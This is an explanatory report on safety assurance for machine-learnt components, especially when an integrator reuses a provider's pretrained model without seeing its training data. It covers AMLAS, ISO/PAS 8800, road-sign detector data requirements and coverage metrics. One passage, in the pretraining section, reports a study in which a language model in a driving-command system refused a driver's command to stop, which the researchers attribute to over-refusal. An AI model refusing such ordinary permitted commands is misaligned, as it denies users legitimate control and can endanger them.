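# Data-based safety assurance for machine learning when the integrator cannot see the training data

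## Safety cases, pretrained models and the position of the integrator

Data-based safety assurance justifies confidence in a machine-learnt component by pointing to the data used to train and test it. Engineers work out what the component must do for the product to be safe, derive from that what the training and test data must contain, collect data to match, and check the result. This works best when one project controls both the data and the product, which is often no longer the case. A company (the integrator) may take a model that another organisation (the provider) has already trained, adapt it a little and build it into a car or a medical device. The integrator has to argue that the product is safe, but it usually cannot see the provider's data, and those data were not collected for its product.

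### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence to support it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that standards and regulations in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control require one. A very small safety case might run like this:

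- Claim: the car stops in time at stop signs.
- Argument: it will do so if the camera system finds each sign from 80 metres away and the brakes can halt the car within that distance.
- Evidence: test results for the camera system on recorded drives, and braking measurements on a wet road.

Anyone who doubts the claim can now question specific parts of it, such as whether 80 metres is enough on ice, or whether the recorded drives were similar to the roads where people will use the car.

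Engineers often draw such arguments in goal-structuring notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), gives the current definition. Rectangles hold claims, or "goals", parallelograms hold the reasoning that links a claim to smaller ones, circles hold references to evidence, and ovals marked with an A hold assumptions. In the example, the claim about stopping would go at the top, with separate claims about the camera and the brakes below it and a test report under each. The notation allows no loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself. A hollow diamond under a claim means that its support is still undeveloped.

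SCSC is explicit that a diagram of an argument records only what its author asserts, and that the reader has to decide whether the support is good enough.

### Why machine learning upset the older practice

With conventional software, much of the safety argument follows a written specification. Engineers state what the program must do, programmers turn each statement into code, and testers check the code against the statement. Engineers can't do this for recognising a stop sign, because a high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers and no one knows how to write rules over those numbers that separate a stop sign in the rain from a red advertising board.

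Supervised learning avoids the problem by using examples. The engineers start from a training set of *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), in which each x is an image and each y is the correct answer, usually a label that a person has attached. They assume that y = f(x) for some function f, but they cannot write f down. Training finds a function h that approximates f on the examples, and the engineers hope that h also approximates f on images outside the training set. The examples are the only detailed description of f that anybody has, which is why Paterson and colleagues describe machine-learning development as replacing detailed specifications with representative data sets.

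The data replace written requirements only in part. Engineers still write requirements for a learned component, such as the minimum share of signs it must find, but these set how often the component must be right and leave the data to define most of what counts as right. The requirements also have to reflect which mistakes matter. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give the example of a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70, though a plain accuracy score counts each as one error. They add that developers often like the vagueness of requirements that are implicit in the data, but that it becomes a serious problem for rare events such as safety incidents. Such events hardly appear in the data, so the data hardly specify how the component should handle them.

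Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that conventional functional safety standards have failed to address the particular features of machine-learning software. Newer methods therefore include the data in the safety case. This is awkward for an integrator that cannot see the training data, because that data is the most detailed part of the specification.

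### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Pretraining is the first and largest round of training, usually on broad data that the provider did not choose for any one product. A large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in documents from a large part of the web, and an image model may learn from millions of general photographs. This produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The provider does this work and pays for it, which is much of the reason others use pretrained models.

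Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller data set chosen for a particular task. The integrator can do this, or the provider can do it on the integrator's behalf. Engineers also use the term transfer learning for reusing weights from an old task in a new one.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. The integrator writes instructions in plain language, and the model receives them with each input. Prompting works with language models and with models that take text alongside images, but not with an ordinary road-sign detector, which takes no text input.

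A provider's training can introduce behaviour into the product that the integrator did not ask for. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested four commercial language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into commands for the car. They used 30 standard spoken commands covering motorways, junctions and parking. One model refused a command to stop. The researchers attribute this to over-refusal, a tendency to reject reasonable requests that originates with the provider. They present the trial as evidence that such failures exist, not as an estimate of their frequency, but even one refusal shows the difficulty for an integrator who had no part in the training that produced it.

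### Four levels of access

How much an integrator can find out depends on what the provider hands over. The possibilities fall roughly into four levels.

| What the integrator has | What it can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An interface only | Send inputs, read outputs, write prompts; fine-tune if the provider offers it | The weights, the data and often any say over when the model changes |
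| The weights | Keep a fixed copy, run it on its own hardware, fine-tune it, examine its internals | Any account of the pretraining data |
| The weights and a description of the data | Compare the description with the conditions its product will meet | A way to check the description against the data |
| The weights and the data themselves | Search, count, sample and relabel the data | Data collected for its own product |

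Access through an interface alone is poorly suited to a function that has to react within a fraction of a second. Some of the models that Feakins and colleagues tried took many seconds to answer. A car maker that wants a road-sign detector will therefore normally want the model's weights. Many integrators get the weights but nothing more, so they can run and alter the model freely but know almost nothing about the data it was trained on.

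Full access is better than any other level of access, but it still gives the integrator less control than a developer has over its own model. The integrator can discover that the pretraining data contain few foggy roads, but it cannot change which images the provider collected before training.

Feakins and colleagues describe this as a break with the industry norm, under which a manufacturer could require good practice at every step from data collection to model testing. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a study of large pretrained models in software for machines that act on the physical world, raises the same concern. It lists the models' limited transparency among the obstacles to certification, because auditors cannot trace how a model was produced.

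### AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learnt component. Hawkins and colleagues published it in February 2021. Hawkins said in the University of York's *AAIP launches new guidance to assure the safety of machine learned components* (2021) that the team had found no clear and detailed assurance process to run alongside machine-learning development. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a GSN pattern, which is an argument template that a project fills in with its own details and evidence. The same six researchers published a journal version in 2025, with Paterson as first author.

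AMLAS is guidance, published with a disclaimer of responsibility for any loss resulting from its use. It deals only with the learned component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. It concentrates on off-line supervised learning, in which training ends before the component goes into service, and a footnote in the journal version excludes generative models such as large language models. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, had to adapt the method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. An integrator can therefore apply AMLAS within its stated scope to a pretrained image detector, but not to a language model.

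The car industry's counterpart is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It extends ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's state of charge, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers components that are not AI models.

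ISO judged that AI uses vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. ISO/PAS 8800 instead gives principles for an assurance argument that each project must write for itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the change from the older standards as a shift in focus from the implementation to the data and the tools. It also criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into performance targets for the AI component. AMLAS makes the same assumption.

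Whether ISO/PAS 8800 applies depends on where the model runs, not on who trained it. It covers a trained model installed in the car. According to ISO's summary, it excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle but includes the vehicle's interaction with them. If a car consulted a model on the provider's server, the car's interaction with the model would be within scope, but the model's development would not.

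PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a grade below a full International Standard. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 and in March registered proposals for a full standard in several parts. The first two are ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on vocabulary and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. Machine learning is left to later parts. Work on a companion report of worked applications began in June, according to the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). For now, the 2024 text is still the current version for integrators.

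### The road-sign detector

The worked examples for AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 use the same road-sign detector. Paterson and colleagues use it to illustrate AMLAS, and Hawkins (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to it in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for BSI, the British standards body. Because Hawkins helped to write AMLAS, the close agreement between the two examples is not an independent check on either.

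The detector receives frames from a video camera on a self-driving car. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label, such as "stop sign". Other components combine these results over time, keep a record of what is around the car and decide when to brake. The car operates within an operational design domain (ODD), a stated set of conditions such as road types, weather and light.

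The safety requirements for stop signs come from an analysis of the whole vehicle. The analysts ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and how many signs the car will pass in that distance. They then work out how many frames the car needs in order to respond safely to one sign, and how far off it must see the sign to stop without braking hard. The AMLAS example arrives at three requirements:

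- The detector shall correctly detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign on the route, the probability that the detector reports one shall be under 1% in each frame.
- The detector shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

A car that misses a sign can enter a junction at speed, and one that detects a sign that isn't there can brake unnecessarily with another vehicle close behind. Position matters because a sign on a motorway exit does not apply to traffic staying on the motorway, and a car that misjudges the sign's position may stop on the main carriageway. Hawkins words the false-detection requirement less clearly in the BSI report, but the intended limit appears to be the same.

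At 30 mph a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, the detector processes about 180 frames showing the sign, and these figures allow it to fail on nine of them. At the same frame rate, a detector just inside the 1% limit could report a non-existent stop sign about once every three seconds, so the car also depends on later components not to brake because of a single frame.

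The 95% figure can also hide important failures. If it is an average over all frames, which the BSI wording allows, a detector could meet it by finding nineteen signs in every frame and always missing the twentieth. If the missed signs are the ones in fog or behind branches, the average would hide the failure that matters. This is a large part of why both frameworks also address which conditions the data contain.

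To save time and computing cost, the developers in the example also start from a network that had already served in the perception system of an autonomous truck. They argue that trucks and cars meet similar features on the road, so the old weights should be close to the ones they need. They then check their data requirements against a collection of road images from Germany, which are not the images used to train the truck's network. Their justification for reusing the network rests on a judgement about how alike the two driving tasks are. That judgement is easy to accept for a truck and a car, but much harder to accept when the starting point is a general model trained on images from all over the web, for no particular vehicle, by a company that will not tell the integrator which images it used.

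## How AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 derive training data from safety requirements

Under both AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800, developers work out what their data must contain before they collect it. They start from a way the product could hurt someone and finish with a list of properties that anyone with access to the data can check. AMLAS describes the steps in more detail, so we follow the stop-sign requirement through AMLAS first and then turn to ISO/PAS 8800.

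### From a missed stop sign to a score of 0.90

The vehicle's safety analysts started from the hazard of a missed stop sign and derived the 95% detection requirement and the limits on false detections and position. These requirements do not depend on machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues want this independence at the first stage because the car needs the same performance whatever technology finds the signs.

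At the second stage the developers restate the requirements as things they can measure on a trained model. They must include at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, which means continuing to perform well when the input differs somewhat from the training data. Paterson and colleagues give the detector one of each:

- MLR1: the mean average precision for stop signs shall be no less than 0.90.
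- MLR2: the detector shall satisfy MLR1 across all the conditions in the table below.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0°, 30°, 60° |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | none, minor, severe |

The developers pick features that they know or expect will cause problems for the detector, and agree on the levels with experts on the driving environment. The safety case also has to justify the list of features, because a condition missing from it is left out of every later step. Snow, for example, is not in the table.

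Mean average precision (mAP) is a common score for object detectors. To calculate it, testers first decide which detections are correct. They compare the detector's box with the box a person drew around the same sign, and divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IOU). If two boxes are 40 pixels square and one is 10 pixels to the right of the other, they share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the IOU is 0.6. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IOU reaches a chosen minimum, often 0.5.

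Two ratios then describe how well the detector does:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
- recall = correct detections ÷ all signs present

The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the engineers choose how high the score must be before a box counts. If they lower this threshold, the detector finds more signs but usually also reports more things that are not signs, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the average precision is the area under it:

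AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. A perfect detector scores 1. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all object classes, so for stop signs alone it equals their average precision.

Paterson and colleagues chose mAP because it reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors in a single number, but good performance on one can hide poor performance on another. Suppose a detector never reports a stop sign that isn't there, but finds only 90% of the signs in the test images however low the threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and zero after that, so the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.90. This detector meets MLR1 but misses 10% of the signs, when the original safety requirement allows it to miss only 5%. It might still be safe if all the missed signs were beyond the 80-metre range of that requirement, but the score does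 not show whether they were.

The developers therefore have to justify the figure of 0.90. For position, both Paterson and colleagues and Hawkins propose calculating distances from the video images and showing that an IOU bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre requirement. As worded, this check would show that a detector that fails MLR1 is unsafe, but the safety case needs to show that a detector that passes MLR1 is safe. Hawkins and colleagues suggest broader checks, in which experts review the requirements or engineers simulate a system that meets them and observe how it behaves.

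Paterson and colleagues list the definition of precise metrics as an open question. Any weakness in the metrics carries over to the data, because developers derive the data requirements from MLR1 and MLR2 rather than from the hazard itself.

### The four kinds of data requirement

In the third stage, the developers write data requirements, which specify the characteristics the data must have if a model trained on it is to meet its safety requirements. The data requirements must cover relevance, accuracy, completeness and balance, four properties that the York researchers identified in an earlier literature survey.

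Relevance is how closely the data match the system and the surroundings in which the model will work. The road-sign example has two relevance requirements. DR1 requires the images to be sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera, which according to Hawkins includes the type of camera and its position on the vehicle. DR2 requires every road sign in the images to be one found on UK roads. An aerial photograph of a junction would fail DR1 even if it showed stop signs.

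Accuracy mostly concerns labels. DR3 requires each box to contain the whole sign, including any part hidden behind a branch or a lorry. Without such a rule, one labeller might box only the visible part and another might estimate the whole outline. The detector would learn a mixture of the two, and the mAP would also suffer because testers calculate the IOU from the same kind of hand-drawn box. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images to show how much labels can matter. Three specialists first labelled the images by majority vote, then settled their disagreements by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels.

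AMLAS calls data coverage "completeness", the extent to which a data set contains the relevant conditions of the ODD and their combinations. DR5 requires samples for each viable combination of the features in the table above. There are up to 1,728 such combinations, not counting the different types of sign.

Balance concerns the number of samples of each kind. DR4 requires an equal number of samples for every sign in the Highway Code or, in the BSI version, in the UK's 2016 traffic-sign regulations. Hawkins and colleagues warn that data can be balanced between classes but unbalanced in some other way that matters. Their example is DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure. 93.6% of its training data came from male patients, although doctors would use the model for women too.

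These five requirements differ in how closely they follow from the safety requirements. DR5 follows directly, because it takes its list of conditions from MLR2. DR1 and DR2 come from the description of the car and the roads it will use. DR4 is harder to trace. The stop-sign hazard does not imply that the detector should see as many pictures of deer warnings as of stop signs, and one could argue on safety grounds for many more stop signs. Elsewhere, Paterson and colleagues ask only for a sufficient number of samples in each class, which is easier to defend but does not specify the number. They also list justifying the four properties from a safety perspective as an unsolved problem. This step depends heavily on expert judgement, so "derive" overstates how strictly some of the data requirements follow from the safety requirements.

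### Collecting and checking the images

The next step is to produce three separate data sets. The developers use the development data to build models and the internal test data to compare them. Once they consider a model fit for release, an independent team tests it on the verification data, which the developers have never seen. The BSI example has about 52,000 German road images in 43 classes of sign, and the developers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing.

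They then check the data against each requirement. AMLAS calls this validating the data.

| Requirement | What the developers found | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images like those from the car's camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical | Accepted the images |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Some signs do not apply in the UK | Removed them |
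| DR3: the whole sign inside each box | People draw the boxes by hand and can make mistakes | Trained the labellers and checked a random sample |
| DR4: equal numbers of each sign | Too few wildlife warnings and too many speed limits | Merged the wildlife warnings into one class and left out some of the speed limits |
| DR5: every viable combination of conditions | Too few images with heavy rain | Added synthetic images |

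Removing German signs satisfies DR2 as worded, but the German photographs contain no examples of signs that exist in the UK but not in Germany, so they cannot provide the equal number of every UK sign that DR4 requires. Merging the wildlife warnings makes the classes more even, but the detector can then no longer tell a deer warning from a warning of some other animal. That is probably harmless if the car reacts to all wildlife warnings in the same way, but the safety case would have to show that it does.

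Hawkins explains that the developers added fog to the synthetic images with simple mathematical models, but used generative AI to add glare and rain and checked a random sample of the results. The generative AI learned what glare and rain look like from its own training data, which DR1 to DR5 do not cover. Even in this textbook example, some of the content comes from data that the project did not specify.

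AMLAS allows discrepancies between the data and the requirements, but developers must justify them and record the justification with the validation results. Hawkins and colleagues accept, for instance, that it is not practicable to film young children running in front of fast cars. Developers may also reuse data that someone else collected if they explain why the data suit the new purpose. The guidance gives the example of JAAD, an open collection of pedestrian videos that is thoroughly labelled but covers a limited range of road crossings, so a project might need to justify relying on it. Even where the original collectors documented their work, the new project may have to check the labels again. All of this assumes that the project has the data.

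The verification team tests the finished model last, adding images at the extremes of each condition and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Hawkins reports an analysis with DeepCert, a method that provides both test results and mathematical proofs, in which the chosen detector kept its mAP at the required 0.9 until artificial haze reached a level of 0.5. To use this as evidence for MLR2, the team still has to work out how a haze level of 0.5 compares with the "high" fog in the table. If fog on the car's routes can be thicker than this haze level, the developers can get more foggy images, or the vehicle's designers can agree to limit how much fog the car will operate in.

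The developers can also return to a previous stage because of earlier results. If internal tests showed that the detector failed more often in bright sunlight, they would go back to the data stage and collect more sunny images.

### The evidence and the data argument

AMLAS gives each document and data set a letter so that the safety case can refer to it. The data stage's outputs have the letters L to T, except R, which is an input.

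| Artefact | Name | Content |
|---|---|---|
| L | Data requirements | In the example, DR1 to DR5 |
| M | Data requirements justification report | Reasons for believing that the requirements are sufficient |
| N | Development data | Images for building the model |
| O | Internal test data | Images for comparing candidate models |
| P | Verification data | Images for the independent check |
| Q | Data generation log | Decisions made in collecting, processing and augmenting the data |
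| R | Data argument pattern | The blank GSN template |
| S | Data validation results | The check of the data against the requirements, with reasons for any gaps |
| T | Data argument | The template filled in for the project |

The data argument has seven claims:

- G3.1: the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - G3.2: the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies its safety requirements. The evidence is the justification report (M).
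  - G3.3: the data satisfy the data requirements. The data generation log (Q) supplies the context.
    - G3.4: the data meet the relevance requirements.
    - G3.5: the data meet the completeness requirements.
    - G3.6: the data meet the accuracy requirements.
    - G3.7: the data meet the balance requirements.

The validation results (S) support each claim from G3.4 to G3.7. The project also has to justify using only these four types of requirement.

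G3.2 and G3.3 can fail separately. A project could collect exactly the images its requirements specify, but the requirements themselves could be wrong, for instance because they leave out snow. Only G3.2 covers that error, and it is the harder claim to support. The guidance suggests expert review and statistical analysis, but neither worked example explains why DR1 to DR5 are sufficient.

G3.2 is a modest claim, since it refers only to what is "possible". Hawkins and colleagues write that it is "not possible to claim that the data alone can guarantee" that the model will meet its safety requirements. Two teams could train on the same 52,000 images and end up with detectors of very different quality if one team chose a poor model or ran the training process badly.

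Applying one set of requirements to all three data sets also causes a problem. G3.1 and G3.3 cover the verification data, but Paterson and colleagues say that verification data need not be balanced or complete and should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, because the purpose is to find failures. Verification data that met DR4 would be worse for finding them. A project therefore needs separate requirements for its verification data. Hawkins notes in the BSI report that the balance wanted in development data is undesirable in verification data.

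### Where the data argument attaches

The proof that the detector finds stop signs belongs to G2.2, the claim that the model satisfies its safety requirements. The data argument is not a step in that proof. The safety case divides G2.2 into a claim about performance and a claim about robustness, and supports both with results from the verification stage. For the road-sign detector, these results are the mAP on the verification images and the result for haze.

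The data argument connects to G2.2 through an assurance claim point, a place where the reader may want more reason to trust what is asserted in the GSN diagram. The diagram marks each such point with a small black square. Another point leads to a similar argument about how the developers trained the model. Both are confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the evidence or process behind a safety claim and are separate from the claim itself. In much the same way, a laboratory's accreditation affects how far a doctor relies on its blood test results.

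Hawkins and colleagues explain the arrangement by comparing it with ordinary software, where engineers want assurance about the development process as well as test results. There is at least as much reason to want this for a learned component, because the verification team can test only some of the situations the car will meet, and whether the detector copes with the others depends a good deal on its training data.

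If an integrator cannot complete the data argument, it can still use verification results to show how the detector performed on images that it collected itself. However, it loses a reason to expect similar performance elsewhere. The data argument and the verification evidence are also not fully independent, because G3.1 covers the verification data too. If those images are unrepresentative or badly labelled, the verification evidence is also weak.

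### Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with data in clause 11, which takes up about sixteen pages. ISO's contents list gives the largest share of them, about six, to the safety analysis of data sets. ISO sells the full text for 227 Swiss francs, but Hawkins lists the main requirements in the BSI report. Developers must:

- define a lifecycle for their data sets, from gathering and creation through safety analysis, verification and validation to management and maintenance
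- set up this lifecycle so that they can revise the data when safety requirements change or the system shows weaknesses in use
- identify the properties of the data that matter for safety, and use them throughout the lifecycle
- analyse the data sets for insufficiencies, find their root causes and work out whether they could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement
- write dataset requirements that address these insufficiencies and specify countermeasures
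- make sure that the dataset requirements are traceable to the AI safety requirements.

The evidence for clause 11 consists of the lifecycle, the outputs of its phases, the safety analyses and a specification of the dataset requirements. Much of this matches AMLAS. The clearest addition is the safety analysis, in which developers ask how the data could go wrong. In the AMLAS data stage, developers ask what the data need to contain, but there is no separate step for safety analysis. Hawkins's worked example meets the clause with DR1 to DR5 and does not include a safety analysis of the data, though the BSI report says that the example omits some requirements of the specification.

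*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes chips for cars, applies the clause in more detail. It describes the dataset lifecycle as a V-model, in which each design step on the way down has a matching check on the way up. Developers write dataset requirements, design the dataset and produce it. They verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits its intended use, and maintain it once the car is on the road. By these definitions, most of what AMLAS calls data validation is verification, because it compares the data with written requirements.

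Maintenance matters because data go out of date. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* notes that the training data for its battery estimator reflect the conditions at the time of collection, so someone has to monitor the estimator in service and check that the assumptions still hold. A road-sign detector's training data likewise become outdated whenever a government introduces a new sign.

AMLAS has four properties, while Abbaspour and colleagues take nine from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence, for example, means that information must not leak from one data set into another. Developers can violate it without noticing by splitting neighbouring frames of one video between the training data and the test data. The detector then does well on test images that are nearly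 identical to those it was trained on. AMLAS also requires independence, but handles it mainly in the verification stage.

They recommend four established methods for the safety analysis. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a plan. For the road-sign detector, the group might consider a dataset with no stop signs in heavy rain, fewer damaged signs than the car will meet, or the wrong label on temporary signs. For each deviation, the group would ask what the car might do, and write a new dataset requirement if that would be dangerous. The method is systematic, but it takes a lot of work and finds only the problems the group thinks of. Fault tree analysis instead starts from a known hazard, such as the missed stop sign, and traces it back to possible gaps in the data.

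Their sample requirements are simple enough for a program to check. One requires at least 10,000 annotated images for training and validation, with none left unannotated, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. This check catches an error in the labelling process, but it doesn't establish why 10,000 images should be enough. Abbaspour and colleagues say reviewers should trace the requirement back to the AI system requirements and ensure that the number is statistically adequate for the ODD, but their case study contains no calculation for it. Tracing a dataset requirement to its source does not show that the requirement is sufficient. AMLAS addresses sufficiency separately, through G3.2 and the justification report.

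Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), another group at the same company, particularly emphasise traceability in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They say engineers should be able to trace each AI safety requirement to the matching dataset requirements, and each dataset requirement back to the safety requirement it serves. Their example is a module that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. If it mistakes an ordinary road for a motorway, the driver may let go of the wheel where this is not allowed. From this hazard they derive nine AI safety requirements, one of which is that accuracy may not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas or between dry and wet roads.

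The paper stops at the AI safety requirements, but data requirements follow readily from them. To show that the module meets the 2% limit, the developers need labelled recordings from all three kinds of area and in both kinds of weather, with enough of each to measure a difference that small. Linking the recordings to the safety requirements also lets the developers see which recordings they may no longer need if they relax the limit, and which safety requirement is in doubt if they discover that many rural recordings have bad labels.

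### Reinforcement learning, where there is no fixed data set

According to the same paper, the data-related work products of ISO/PAS 8800 apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning is not on that list. It also fits awkwardly with the AMLAS data stage, because the agent produces its own data as it runs and there is no dataset to inspect beforehand.

Imrie and colleagues keep the data stage in their adaptation, AMLAS-RL, but change its outputs. The data requirements (L) and their justification (M) remain. A training plan replaces the development data (N), an internal test plan replaces the internal test data (O), and a verification plan replaces the verification data (P). The training plan covers, for example, the choice of simulator, how each practice run starts and ends, and what the developers will record. An independent team writes the verification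 plan and keeps it from the developers.

The four properties still apply, but their meanings change. If the agent learns in a simulator, accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real-world dynamics, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment adequately. Relevance means that the simulated inputs resemble those of the real system. Balance means that the agent explores widely and returns to situations where appropriate.

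Imrie and colleagues try this on a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The training plan places the vehicle, destination, zones and obstacle at random for each run. These are the results:

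| | Internal test (1,000 random trials) | Verification (500 random trials) | Verification (250 trials starting near the obstacle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.94 steps | 15.51 steps | 23.48 steps |
| Collided with the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle narrowly passes both sets of random trials. With 1,000 trials, chance alone can easily move the success rate by a percentage point or two, so 60.2% is weak evidence that the true rate is above 60%. The figures for unsafe zones are averages, and an average of 16 steps is compatible with many missions that last well over 20 steps. When the verification team started the vehicle close to the obstacle, it failed two of the three requirements, and the researchers recommend returning to the data stage to reconsider all three plans. Random placement could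 produce such starts during training, but the plan did not ensure that there were enough of them. This is similar to having too few images of heavy rain in the data for the road-sign detector.

In the model learning stage, developers design the reward function, which scores the agent's actions. But the reward influences where the agent goes, and so what data it learns from. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between the data and learning stages and leave it to future work.

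With AMLAS-RL, developers can argue about training data without a fixed data set by arguing about the process that generates the data. The delivery vehicle's developers could do this because they chose the simulator, wrote the training plan and could change both when the vehicle failed. An integrator that receives a pretrained model as finished weights also has no data set to show, but it did not write the provider's training plan and normally cannot ask the provider to run it again.

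## What a data-coverage argument claims and proves

An integrator who cannot see the pretraining data cannot check its coverage, which AMLAS calls completeness. How much the integrator loses depends on how much a coverage argument proves for a developer who has every image.

### How to measure coverage

To measure coverage, a developer picks the dimensions, which are the conditions that may affect the model, and divides each into levels. Fog might have the levels "none" and "some", and light might have "day" and "night". One level from each dimension makes a cell, such as foggy nights. If there are k dimensions with m₁, m₂, …, mₖ levels, there are m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ cells, less any that cannot occur in the ODD. The developer also sets a threshold t, the number of samples a cell needs before it counts as covered. Then:

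coverage = viable cells with at least t samples ÷ all viable cells

A coverage figure means little without its threshold, the number of examples a combination of conditions needs to count as covered. Suppose a data set has 700 photographs of clear days, 200 of clear nights, 95 of foggy days and 5 of foggy nights. Coverage is 100% if the threshold is one photograph but 75% if it is ten, because there are too few photographs of foggy nights.

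The definitions in use do not set a threshold. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a data set complete if it "sufficiently" covers the whole ODD, and each project's data requirements must specify what is sufficient, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). DR5, the completeness requirement for the road-sign detector, contains no number, so one image per combination would satisfy its literal wording.

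Counting also requires recording the conditions in every image. The BSI example has about 52,000 images and six conditions, so people or software must fill in about 312,000 entries. If they record light rain as heavy rain, the count will show a cell as covered when it is not.

### Representativeness and balance

A data set is representative if its distribution matches the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use. It is balanced if it has equal numbers of each class, or of each level of some other feature. People often confuse these two properties with coverage, but a data set can have any one of the three without the other two.

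Suppose a car meets only speed-limit signs and stop signs, in clear weather or fog. The table shows a made-up operational profile and three data sets of 1,000 images each. The threshold for coverage is 50 images per cell.

| | Speed limit, clear | Speed limit, fog | Stop, clear | Stop, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational profile | 88% | 2% | 9.8% | 0.2% |
| Representative only | 880 | 20 | 98 | 2 |
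| Balanced only | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Covered only | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The representative set is the best guide to how often the detector will fail in ordinary driving, but it has only two pictures of a stop sign in fog. The balanced set keeps the detector from favouring speed limit signs just because they are common, but it has no pictures taken in fog. The covered set has plenty of fog, but its average failure rate would be a poor guide to ordinary driving because fog is about nine times as common in it as on the roads.

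The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Sufficiency of training data*, a short guidance page from York, conflates representativeness with coverage. It sets the objective that training data be "sufficiently representative" of the operating environment, then explains that the data must provide "sufficient coverage" of all operating scenarios. The representative set in the table meets the objective but does not provide the coverage that the explanation requires.

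A large enough data set can be representative and still provide coverage. If images of stop signs in fog make up 0.2% of the profile, developers who want 50 of them while keeping to the profile need 25,000 images in all. For rarer conditions the total soon becomes impractically large, so developers add extra rare cases and accept a distribution that no longer matches the road. *Machine Learning Application Approval*, written for EASA by an outside team, describes this trade-off as necessary because a model will not learn rare cases properly unless developers amplify them. No data set can be both representative and balanced if some classes are more common on the road than others.

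### Two counts for road signs

Hawkins and colleagues work through a count for a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They use seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, from 0% to 70% of the sign hidden:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 cells

In their example, a systematic check of the data might then find no picture of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. They add that completeness is impossible for most practical systems, and that the check should instead show where the data are incomplete and why this does not undermine the system's assurance.

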